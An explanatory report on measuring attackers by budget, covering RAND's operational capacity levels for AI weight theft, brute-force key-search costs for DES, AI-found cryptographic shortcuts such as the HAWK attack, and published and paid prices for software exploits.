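# Exploit prices and attack costs as measures of an attacker's resources

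## What does it mean to define an attacker by budget?

In computer security, a threat model describes the attackers that a system has to withstand. Planners can define these attackers by type, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, by the techniques they are expected to use, or by budget, as in "an operation with up to $1 million to spend". Defining attackers by budget helps a company decide how much protection to buy, and some developers of advanced AI systems now refer to such definitions when they state how well they will guard their models against theft. A budget means little, though, until planners work out what an attacker could buy with it.

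Much of an attacker's budget goes on people and equipment, and some goes on ways of breaking in. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Some exploits allow remote code execution, which means running one's own code on another machine over a network. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, though the word can also mean an exploit for such a flaw. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch, but can still be exploited on systems that have not been updated. Breaking into a well-defended product often requires an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that gets the attacker past one defence after another. An exploit broker is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to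 governments. A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to people who report flaws to it.

### Budget, time, probability and goal

A system is secure against a budget B if an attacker who spends up to B within a time T reaches a given goal with probability below p.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by the probability that it resists an attack involving a given amount of effort. They adapted the idea from reliability engineering, which measures a machine by the probability that it runs for a stated time without failing. They replaced time with the attacker's effort because a badly flawed system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort included financial cost, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. In one of their examples, a bribe, the chance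 of success depends on the size of the offer and hardly at all on time. A budget-based definition covers only the financial part of effort, so it has to specify time, experience and ability as separate conditions.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when those conditions are left out. A company announces that its customer database is "secure against $1 million". Suppose that a team costing $10,000 a month has a 2% chance of copying the database each month, independent of the other months. In one year the team spends $120,000 and has about a 22% chance of success. The full $1 million pays for 100 months, which raises the probability to about 87%. The announcement is reasonably accurate if T is a year. Without T, it also covers a campaign of more than eight years that the attacker would probably win.

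The same announcement also needs p, a threshold for the attacker's chance of success. Somebody with $50 might guess a password, so no system is certain to withstand even a tiny budget, and if "secure" only means that the attacker might fail, every system is secure. If the attacker has a 22% chance of success over a year, the database is secure under a threshold of one in four but not one in ten. The claim also depends on the attacker's goal. The team might need only one convincing email to read one employee's messages, but several years to copy all the customer records. "Secure against $1 million" could then be false for the messages and true for the records, so readers can't tell what the company is claiming unless they know which it meant.

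Few published threat models fill in all of these terms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected attacker descriptions from the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found many bare labels, such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". One of the fullest descriptions came from the AI company Magic, whose 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, "spending 3 months and $1m in compute", who has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies a budget, a time, a goal and a level of skill, but gives p only as "substantial".

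### RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research institute RAND (2024), uses a more elaborate scheme. The report examines how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned parameters that hold its abilities. Its researchers consulted experts and graded attacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

| Level | People | Time | Budget ceiling | What the operation starts with |
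|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
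| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

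Each row is a point of comparison. An operation belongs at OC3, for instance, if it is roughly as capable as ten such professionals working under those conditions, or somewhat less capable. The levels are cumulative, and RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum. The researchers acknowledge that their single scale combines several different factors, and they tell readers to treat each level's title as an intuitive example and to follow the full definition where the two differ.

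Budget is one of several criteria that define each level, and the others matter a good deal. Dividing each budget ceiling by the headcount gives $1,000 per person at OC1, $10,000 at OC2, $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. At OC4 the $100,000 has to last a year, roughly a professional salary in a rich country. The definition, "a total budget of up to $10 million on the specific operation", does not specify whether wages count towards the ceiling. If they do, an OC4 operation has little left for exploits, and if they do not, it has $10 million for exploits and other purchases.

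The money column fits insiders worst. A disgruntled senior researcher may have almost no budget and still be a serious threat, because the researcher already has access that an outside group would have to pay for. RAND put insiders at OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against other OC3 attackers, so the $1 million figure doesn't indicate what insiders can spend. The infrastructure column also matters because, as RAND warns, an attacker who already owns the tools pays far less for one more attack than the tools cost to build.

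Before RAND published its levels, the US Defense Science Board's 2013 report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, sorted attackers into six tiers and attached a dollar figure to each. Each figure is the nominal investment an attacker needs to operate at that tier at all, which runs to billions of dollars for the top two tiers, whereas RAND's ceilings apply to one operation. A state could have spent billions on its capabilities and still run a particular attack for less than $10 million. The Board also pointed out that the most capable attackers use the simplest methods that will achieve their aim, partly to avoid exposing their best ones. A budget is therefore a limit on what an attacker could spend, and actual spending may be well below it.

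RAND's levels don't give a numerical probability that a system will thwart an attack. The report pairs each operational capacity level with a security level, and a system at one of the first four can "likely thwart" the corresponding operations, or most of them. The standard for the fifth is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, notes that RAND describes the attacker in numbers, but that the whole criterion would be quantitative only if "likely" were also given a probability.

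Elsewhere in the report, RAND comes closer to giving a probability. Its experts rated how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each level of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with commonplace defences, and each score covers a single operation. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if it does not complete the theft. A five-point score for one step is still far from a probability for the whole theft.

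Defining an attacker by the budget for a single operation also requires some idea of how many operations to expect. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If a system stopped 99% of such operations and faced 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. This is an extreme case, since no state is likely to aim all of its operations at one company.

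Zhang's own proposal gives money a similar place, as one of six attributes that describe an attacker. The others are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure and time. Its highest financial tier starts at $10 million, so an attacker with $11 million is in the same tier as one with OC5's $1 billion. Tests that imitate an attacker may not use a budget at all. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that teams simulating an OC5 attack receive insider credentials, access to buildings, inside knowledge of the system and the kind of network access that a zero-day would provide. These are some of the things that an attacker with a $1 billion budget could be expected to obtain.

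In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It added new attack methods and defences but reproduced the 2024 definitions of the five levels with every dollar figure unchanged, although AI had made it cheaper to find flaws since 2024.

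### Why planners choose money

Defining attackers by budget puts very different attackers on one scale. It is hard to say whether ten criminals working for three months are more dangerous than one specialist with a purchased zero-day, but a planner can at least compare what the two operations cost. Researchers who test AI systems on security tasks measure by cost for the same reason. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents at attack and defence, an agent counts as solving a hacking challenge at a given budget only if its spending on the model stays within that budget. Two agents that solve the same number of challenges with unlimited funds can solve quite different numbers when capped at a few dollars.

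A sum of money can also be compared with the value of whatever the system protects. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. By this measure, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

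That condition often fails, because many organisations run the same software. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another until somebody detects it and the maker issues a patch. Let s be the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the cost of the punishment, and d the chance that any one use exposes the exploit. Each theft then brings an expected profit of sL − cF, and since the thief can expect to use the exploit 1/d times, its total value is

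E = (sL − cF) / d.

Suppose each use of an exploit has a 50% chance of stealing $100,000, a 1% chance of a punishment that costs the thief the equivalent of $1 million, and a 20% chance of exposing the exploit. Each use earns the thief $40,000 on average, and the exploit is worth $200,000. A thief would gain by paying $150,000 for it, although no single victim holds more than $100,000. A company that compared the $150,000 only with its own assets would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Defenders could halve the exploit's value by doubling the chance of exposure.

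Schechter and Smith modelled only thieves who avoid expected losses, as distinct from adversaries such as terrorists. An intelligence service may want a file that has no market price. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a study of defences that work by raising the attacker's costs, notes more generally that the cost needed to deter an attacker depends on how that attacker values the target, which can differ sharply from how the defender values it. A budget-based definition avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker is willing to spend B. Whether anyone would spend that much on a particular target has to be judged separately.

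A budget sets how much an attacker can spend without specifying who the attacker is, so a rich criminal group and a small state can fall under the same limit. A planner who instead describes the attacker as "a well-resourced state" has not specified how much of its wealth that state would spend on the target.

Another reason for planners to prefer money is that they can check a budget against purchases. If an exploit that would open a system is on sale for $300,000, the claim that the system withstands a $1 million attacker is doubtful. Planners can use three kinds of figures for such checks: the prices that brokers offer for exploits, the bounties that companies pay for reported flaws, and estimates of what a complete attack costs. A broker's price covers the exploit but not the staff and infrastructure needed to use it. Companies pay bounties for reports, often without requiring a working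 attack. Estimates of complete attacks are closest to what a budget-based definition needs, but they depend heavily on which costs the estimator counts.

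## Where has attack cost worked as a measure of security?

Cryptographers described attackers by budget decades before RAND graded them, and they can calculate what a budget buys for one kind of attack. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret string of bits called a key, and only somebody with the key can easily unscramble it. An attacker who has a scrambled message and knows some of the original text can try one key after another until one reproduces the scrambled version. Cryptographers call this exhaustive key search, or brute force. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work.

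Suppose that a dollar's worth of hardware tests R keys a second. An attacker with a budget of B dollars who searches for T seconds then has a chance of success of

p = (R × B × T) / 2ᵏ,

up to a maximum of 1. The formula contains the budget, time and probability that most published threat models fail to specify together, and the goal is simply to recover the key. The cipher's designers choose k, so the only unknown is R, which an engineer can estimate from the speed and price of a chip.

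### A $1 million machine for breaking DES

*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993) estimated R for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted in the 1970s. Many earlier claims about the speed of a DES key search were impossible to verify, so Wiener designed a search chip down to the logic gates, with no plan to build it. DES scrambles text in 16 rounds. Wiener gave each round its own circuit, as on an assembly line, so that the chip would test one key per clock tick, or 50 million keys a second.

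Each chip would cost $10.50 to make. A $100,000 frame would hold 5,760 of them, and a $1 million machine with ten frames would test 2.88 trillion keys a second. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, after 2⁵⁵ attempts, which would take this machine 3.5 hours. A $10 million machine would take 21 minutes. Development would cost another $500,000 or so, mostly for three people's work over ten months.

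Earlier estimates had been far too high. Figures from two other designers, Garon and Outerbridge, implied that a $1 million machine would need nine days in 1995. Wiener's would have been about 60 times faster with 1993 technology. A calculated attack cost is therefore an upper limit, which holds only until somebody designs a better machine or finds a shortcut. Cryptographers had already found two shortcuts for DES, but each needed about 2⁴⁷ blocks of known text encrypted with the same key, roughly a petabyte. Wiener considered them only of theoretical interest. A bigger budget would not have helped much, because the attacker had to get all that data from the victim.

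According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, two companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a DES-breaking machine in 1998. It tested 90 billion keys a second and found a key after 56 hours. A full search at that speed takes about 222 hours, so the builders were somewhat lucky to find it after searching about a quarter of the keys.

### Budgets and key lengths in 1996

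In the mid-1990s, US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and colleagues (1996) assessed how easily various attackers could break 40-bit keys and DES. They considered ordinary computers and two kinds of specialised chip: field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which a buyer can program to behave like custom hardware, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are made for a single task.

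| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Average time (and cost) to find a 40-bit key | Average time (and cost) to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hacker | Tiny | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Pedestrian hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours ($0.08) | 38 years ($5,000) | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes ($0.08) | 556 days ($5,000) | 55 bits |
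| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds ($0.08) | 19 days ($5,000) | 60 bits |
| | | or ASIC | 0.18 seconds ($0.001) | 3 hours ($38) | |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds ($0.08) | 13 hours ($5,000) | 70 bits |
| | | or ASIC | 0.005 seconds ($0.001) | 6 minutes ($38) | |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds ($0.001) | 12 seconds ($38) | 75 bits |

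The small business's row is easy to check. An FPGA that tested 30 million keys a second cost about $400 mounted on a card, so R was 75,000 keys per second per dollar. A budget of $10,000 bought 25 cards, which together tested 750 million keys a second. Dividing 2⁵⁵ by that rate gives 48 million seconds, or 556 days. If the cards ran continuously for three years, they would find about two keys, which gives the cost of $5,000 per key. After one month the business would have searched 2.7% of the keys, with a 2.7% chance of having found the right one.

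Down each column, a larger budget buys a faster search at the same cost per key, because searchers can split the work among as many chips as they can afford. The cost per key falls only when the attacker moves from FPGAs to ASICs, by a factor of about 130. A corporate department with $300,000 would need either 19 days or 3 hours to break DES, depending on whether it could get a custom chip made. Wiener estimated that chip development alone would have cost more than the department's whole budget. An attacker's budget therefore doesn't fully determine what it can do, even in brute-force search.

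Blaze and colleagues did not define how long a key had to last to count as "needed", but the times can be roughly worked out from the table. The hacker with $400 would take about seven months to find a 50-bit key, the small business nine months to find a 55-bit key, and the intelligence agency a little over two months to find a 75-bit key. The corporate department's ASICs, however, would find a 60-bit key in only two days.

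### Adding bits for cheaper hardware

In 1995, Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for protection against the richest attackers. A 75-bit key has 2¹⁹ times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so a search that took the intelligence agency 12 seconds at 56 bits would take about 70 days and cost some $19 million per key. The agency could find only five keys a year, and Blaze and colleagues remarked that its targets would have to be very valuable.

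Encrypted data may need to stay secret for decades, however, and a cipher may stay in use for as long. To allow for cheaper hardware, the authors assumed, following Moore's law, that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives about 13.3 doublings in twenty years, each of which offsets one bit of key length. They rounded this up to 14 bits, which brought the 75 bits to 89, and recommended a minimum of 90. By the same rule, a $300 million machine bought in 2015 would need about 230 days to find a 90-bit key.

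Wiener's 1993 machine would have tested about 2.9 million keys per second per dollar, and the ASICs of late 1995 would have tested 10 to 11 million, about 3.5 to 4 times as many. Moore's law predicts about a threefold improvement over those 28 months. Both were paper designs, and they had an author in common, so the agreement is only modest evidence that attack costs fell at the rate Moore's law predicts.

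Defenders also had a large advantage, because encrypting with a 128-bit key took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, while finding the 128-bit key would have occupied the intelligence agency's machine for more than a quadrillion years. A defender who underestimated the attacker's budget by a factor of a thousand could make up for it by adding ten bits to the key.

Some cryptographers avoided estimating attackers' budgets. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul argued that it is very hard to identify an organisation's attackers, and harder still to gauge their power. They assumed instead that DES had been strong enough for commercial use until 1982, and extrapolated from the computing effort needed to break it. Their method still calculates attack cost, but replaces the attacker's budget with a level of effort that had been acceptable in the past.

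Both methods need an assumption about shortcuts. Blaze and colleagues assumed there were none, but warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption". Under it, the attacker had to search through the keys. Nobody can establish by inspecting a cipher that it has no shortcut, so confidence in a cipher comes from years of failed public attempts to find one.

### When an idea cuts the cost

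In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a shortcut that cut the cost of one attack much faster than cheaper chips could have. The attack targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) that is a candidate for standardisation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind it. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the symmetry reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would take 39 years to match that reduction.

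SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the new attack's running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At an assumed rental price of five cents per core-hour, the attack costs about $18. At the same cost per step, the old attack would have cost about $1.2 billion. By these estimates, the cost fell from above RAND's budget limit for a top-priority state operation to far below its limit for an amateur.

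A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography directed the search for the shortcut, which took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model use. Anyone who reads the published paper can now run the attack and pay only for the computing.

HAWK-256, though, is a challenge version that nobody uses to protect anything. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, noted that the larger HAWK-512 fell from 128 bits of security to at most 108, which still leaves an attack far out of reach. Anthropic also sped up an attack on a weakened form, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that replaced DES. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster but requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), described it as a modest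 improvement on work from 2013. Aumasson thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found no attack on the full cipher.

The work needed to attack a weakened form of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, fell even further than it did for HAWK-256. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds had needed 2⁸⁶ steps, and the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected. Anthropic also reported improving attacks on SHA-1, an older function that produces short fingerprints of files, by less than tenfold. None of the July findings required changes to software in use.

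A set of Anthropic results from November drew more public concern and had even less effect on practical attack costs. The results describe a new attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind NIST's main standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, explained that the attack outperforms older ones only when the problems are extremely large. At the sizes in the standards, it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it is not yet clear whether they will make the standards easier to break.

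### Attacks that outsiders cannot price

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. Its release referred to discoveries by AI companies that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods.

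The NSA advisory did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from its wording that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curves are mathematical structures that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, and P-256 is one of the most common. Unlike DES, they have always been open to attacks faster than brute force, so a 256-bit curve was supposed to provide 128 bits of security. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) pointed out that no public paper says how much of that security remains.

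AI has probably lowered the cost of breaking widely used cryptography, but nobody outside a small group can say by how much. In November, a company that relies on P-256 could have stated that the best known attack took about 2¹²⁸ steps. That figure is now suspect, and no public number has replaced it. The companies' assurance suggests that an attack is still expensive or difficult, but not whether it would cost a few million dollars or a few trillion. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so the relevant cost is the lowest one at any time before the data stops being sensitive.

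Following CIRG's earlier advice would help to restore the calculation. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish which systems they had attacked, what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A failed attack with a known budget is evidence that a system is secure, but outsiders can use that evidence only if the laboratory publishes it.

### Why software flaws are harder to price

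Attack cost worked well as a measure of DES's security because the best known attack was public, so other engineers could check Wiener's chip design and try to improve it. With software, the attacks that matter most are often secret. A planner who estimates the cost of breaking into a browser may not know about a zero-day that offers the cheapest way in. Users of P-256 may now also be unaware of the cheapest attack.

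Almost all the cost of searching for a DES key was computation, too. The searcher knew how many keys there were, could test each one with certainty and could halve the time by doubling the hardware. By contrast, nobody knows how many usable flaws a program contains or how long it will take to find the next one. Skilled people have traditionally done much of the work of finding flaws, and doubling their number does not reliably halve the time. AI models turn some of that work into computation, as the $100,000 HAWK search shows, but nobody could have calculated in advance that $100,000 would be enough.

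The cost of an attack also depends on whether it can be reused. Even after the machine was built, each DES key cost the attacker another $38, whereas the thief in Schechter and Smith's model could use one exploit on many victims. Cryptographic shortcuts such as the one for HAWK are partly similar, since they are expensive to discover but cheap to use each time.

Software attack costs don't fall at a steady rate either. A patch can make a costly exploit worthless against updated machines overnight, and the publication of a working exploit can make an attack on the remaining machines almost free. Defenders have no equivalent of a longer key, which multiplies the attacker's work by a known amount for almost no money. Schechter proposed letting a market set the price of flaws in place of a formula. A market price can show what a flaw costs today, but it doesn't forecast future costs. Blaze and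 colleagues added 14 bits to allow for 20 years of cheaper chips, and a planner would need a similar forecast to adjust RAND's budget ceilings in the same way.

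## What do exploit brokers' prices measure?

Schechter wanted a market to reveal what a flaw costs. Governments, spyware companies and criminals trade exploits privately, and most public prices are advertisements. Only a few actual payments have come to light, through one seller's own account, a leaked email archive, newspaper reporting and a criminal case. In the criminal case, the buyer paid on average less than 1% of the highest price it had advertised. Before working out what $1 million buys, a planner has to know whether each figure is an advertised price or an actual payment.

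### How a sale works

An exploit is awkward to sell because it is information. Miller (2007), who tried to sell his own exploits after five years at the US National Security Agency, described the problem in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*. The buyer wants proof that the exploit works, but a demonstration can give the secret away. Even a description may be enough, because a buyer who learns that a certain file server has a flaw that can be exploited before login knows which small part of the code to search. The seller also has to hurry, because a patch or another researcher's discovery could destroy the exploit's value.

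Brokers help because they know who the buyers are and have some reputation with both sides. Miller sold his exploit through a friend's company, which took 10%. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of published prices, lists commissions of 15% to 17% for two later brokers. Other brokers buy exploits outright and resell them, and outsiders rarely learn their margins.

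The most detailed view of the buyer's side comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) found fairly ordinary corporate purchasing in the emails. The two sides agreed on a specification, and the buyer tested the exploit against it and then paid in instalments.

The specification matters because an exploit works only on certain versions of a product. Hacking Team tested an exploit for Adobe Reader and found that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The broker, Netragard, pointed out that the specification had never included that system, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. A quoted price for "an Adobe Reader exploit" may therefore not cover the computer that an attacker wants to break into.

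Payment in stages protects the buyer against patches. For its first purchases from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, Hacking Team paid roughly half the price at once and, if Adobe had not fixed the flaw, a quarter in each of the next two months. Suppose an $80,000 exploit is sold on these terms and the flaw has a 10% chance of being patched each month. The buyer pays $40,000 immediately, has a 90% chance of paying the next $20,000 and an 81% chance of paying the last $20,000. The expected payment is $74,200, somewhat less than the quoted price.

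If a patch arrives after the final instalment, the buyer bears the loss. Hacking Team bought one Flash exploit for $45,000 in October 2013, and Adobe did not fix the flaw until April 2015, so the exploit cost about $2,600 per month of use. Adobe patched the flaw behind another, bought for $39,000 in April 2015, within a month, and Toropov replaced that exploit free of charge. A planner who gives the attacker a time limit T has to consider how long an exploit is likely to last as well as what it costs. Some sellers also charge to maintain an exploit so that it keeps working as the target software changes.

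The seller may also promise not to sell the exploit to anyone else. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, so he would earn more from non-exclusive sales if he found at least four customers. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), charged much less for exclusivity, offering a Firefox exploit for $105,000 exclusively and $84,000 otherwise. In each case, the code is the same and took the same work to write, so the buyer pays the difference for secrecy, since the maker is less likely to notice a flaw that fewer people use. Miller noted that the buyer can't check whether the seller has kept the promise, because the seller still knows the exploit after selling it.

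Resale also lets a seller charge less for an exploit than it cost to develop. If an exploit costs C to develop and the seller expects n customers, the seller breaks even at a price of C/n. An attacker who buys a non-exclusive exploit may therefore pay only a fraction of what it would cost to develop one.

### Prices that buyers paid

In the summer of 2005, Miller found a flaw in a common Linux server program. Greenberg (2007), in *Now you can SELL security flaw*, identified the program as Samba, which computers use to share files. A year later, after a dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified, Miller offered it to the US government. One agency bid $10,000. Another agreed to his asking price of $80,000 so quickly that he concluded he should have asked for much more.

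The $80,000 depended on the exploit working on a particular version of Linux, where it did not yet work. Miller handed over the code, and the agency spent more than two weeks trying to adapt it. He grew nervous and posted a fingerprint of the file to a public mailing list so he could later prove he had written it first. He then accepted $50,000 without the condition. Miller thought his price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more, because he had nothing to compare it with.

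His other attempt shows how quickly a flaw can lose its value. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked for help selling a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed that it might be worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. A security company first offered $8,000, then agreed to pay $12,000. Microsoft patched the flaw before they could complete the sale, 24 days after the acquaintance had found it.

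Hacking Team's purchases show more of a pattern. It paid Toropov between $39,000 and $45,000 for Flash exploits and Netragard $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit first offered at $100,000. The Reader exploit probably did not include a way out of the sandbox, which limits the harm an intruder can do after taking over a program. Netragard's exploit for escaping the sandbox sold separately for $90,000 to $120,000, so a complete chain would have cost roughly $170,000 to $200,000. VBI wanted about $200,000 for its own pair, one exploit for Reader and one for the Windows kernel. The two brokers' figures are close enough to suggest something like a going rate for this kind of chain around 2014.

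Hacking Team had millions in revenue and government customers, but it could not buy every exploit that was for sale. It dropped its interest in VBI's pair when it heard the price, and money was not its only difficulty. Many sellers dealt only with governments, and VUPEN, a French broker, reserved its iPhone exploits for certain customers. Netragard's head said that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million and that developers often had their own connections to buyers. Hacking Team also appears to have bought an Office exploit that turned out to be fake.

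People copying figures from one list to another can mistake an offer for a sale. In late 2013 VBI and Hacking Team negotiated the price of a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. Tsyrklevich found signs that the purchase never went through. The emails about it tailed off before testing began, and VBI later listed the supposedly exclusive exploit as still available. The 2026 compilation nevertheless records the $95,000 among confirmed sales.

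The best-known price for breaking into an iPhone comes from the press. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, the Washington Post reported in 2021 that the FBI had paid Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way past the passcode on an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. This price was for breaking into a phone the FBI already had. Breaking into the same phone remotely is a different and generally harder task.

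### Prices that brokers advertise

In November 2015 the US-based broker Zerodium published a price list for researchers with exploits to sell. It offered up to $500,000 for a remote takeover of an iPhone, or $1 million during a temporary promotion, and $100,000 for the equivalent on an Android phone. A browser exploit that also escaped the sandbox would earn $80,000, and an exploit that raised an intruder's privileges within an operating system would earn $50,000. Zerodium raised the iPhone maximum to $1.5 million in September 2016 and the Android maximum to $2.5 million by 2019.

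The Android price rose 25-fold in about four years. Android became harder to attack over that time, but more governments also wanted to read messages on phones, and the 2019 price was for a more demanding product, an exploit chain that required no action by the phone's owner. The price list doesn't separate these causes.

Four months before the FBI's purchase, Zerodium was offering researchers $500,000 for a remote iPhone attack, yet the FBI reportedly paid $900,000 for one that required holding the phone. The FBI was an end user buying a finished tool from the firm that had it. It was also in a hurry, in the middle of a court fight with Apple over the same phone. Attackers who buy exploits pay the seller's price, so lists of what brokers pay researchers tend to understate what those brokers' customers pay.

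An advertised maximum commits a broker to very little, because the broker decides whether a submission deserves the top price and pays nothing if no such submission arrives. A large figure also attracts attention, which brings in researchers with lesser exploits to sell. The compilation says brokers generally pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums, but it gives no evidence for that range.

Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, also announced a total budget, which was $30 million for its 2024 programme, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026). That would buy twelve Android chains at Zerodium's 2019 maximum price. Trend Micro also looked at an archived price list from Nvwa, a defunct Chinese buying programme, which priced flaws in edge devices well below flaws in phones and laptops. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access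 gateways, sit between a company's network and the internet. An attacker who wants the company's files may be able to get in through one of them without buying the most expensive exploits on the list.

The highest of those prices came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker that in 2023 offered up to $20 million for exploits against iPhones and Android phones. That is eight times Zerodium's Android maximum and twice the budget that RAND assigns to an entire OC4 operation. A court case has revealed some of what the broker paid, and without that evidence it would be hard to judge how seriously to take the offer.

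### Eight exploits for $1.3 million

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole at least eight "cyber-exploit components" from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million. On 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced him, the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identified the broker as Operation Zero.

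The $1.3 million comes to $162,500 for each of the eight components, or about 0.8% of the $20 million maximum. If Operation Zero had paid the contracts in full, the average would have been $500,000, or 2.5%. The price received and the advertised price are for different goods sold in different circumstances, so comparing them does not show that exploits really sell for about a hundredth of the advertised price.

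The $20 million was the top price for attacks on phones, and a complete attack on a modern phone usually takes a chain of several exploits. Williams sold components, and the Justice Department did not disclose which products they attacked. The defence said that he had sold only those "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. A defence lawyer has reason to play down the harm, but Williams had access to a whole catalogue, and it would be odd for him to receive so little for eight items if they were all of the best kind.

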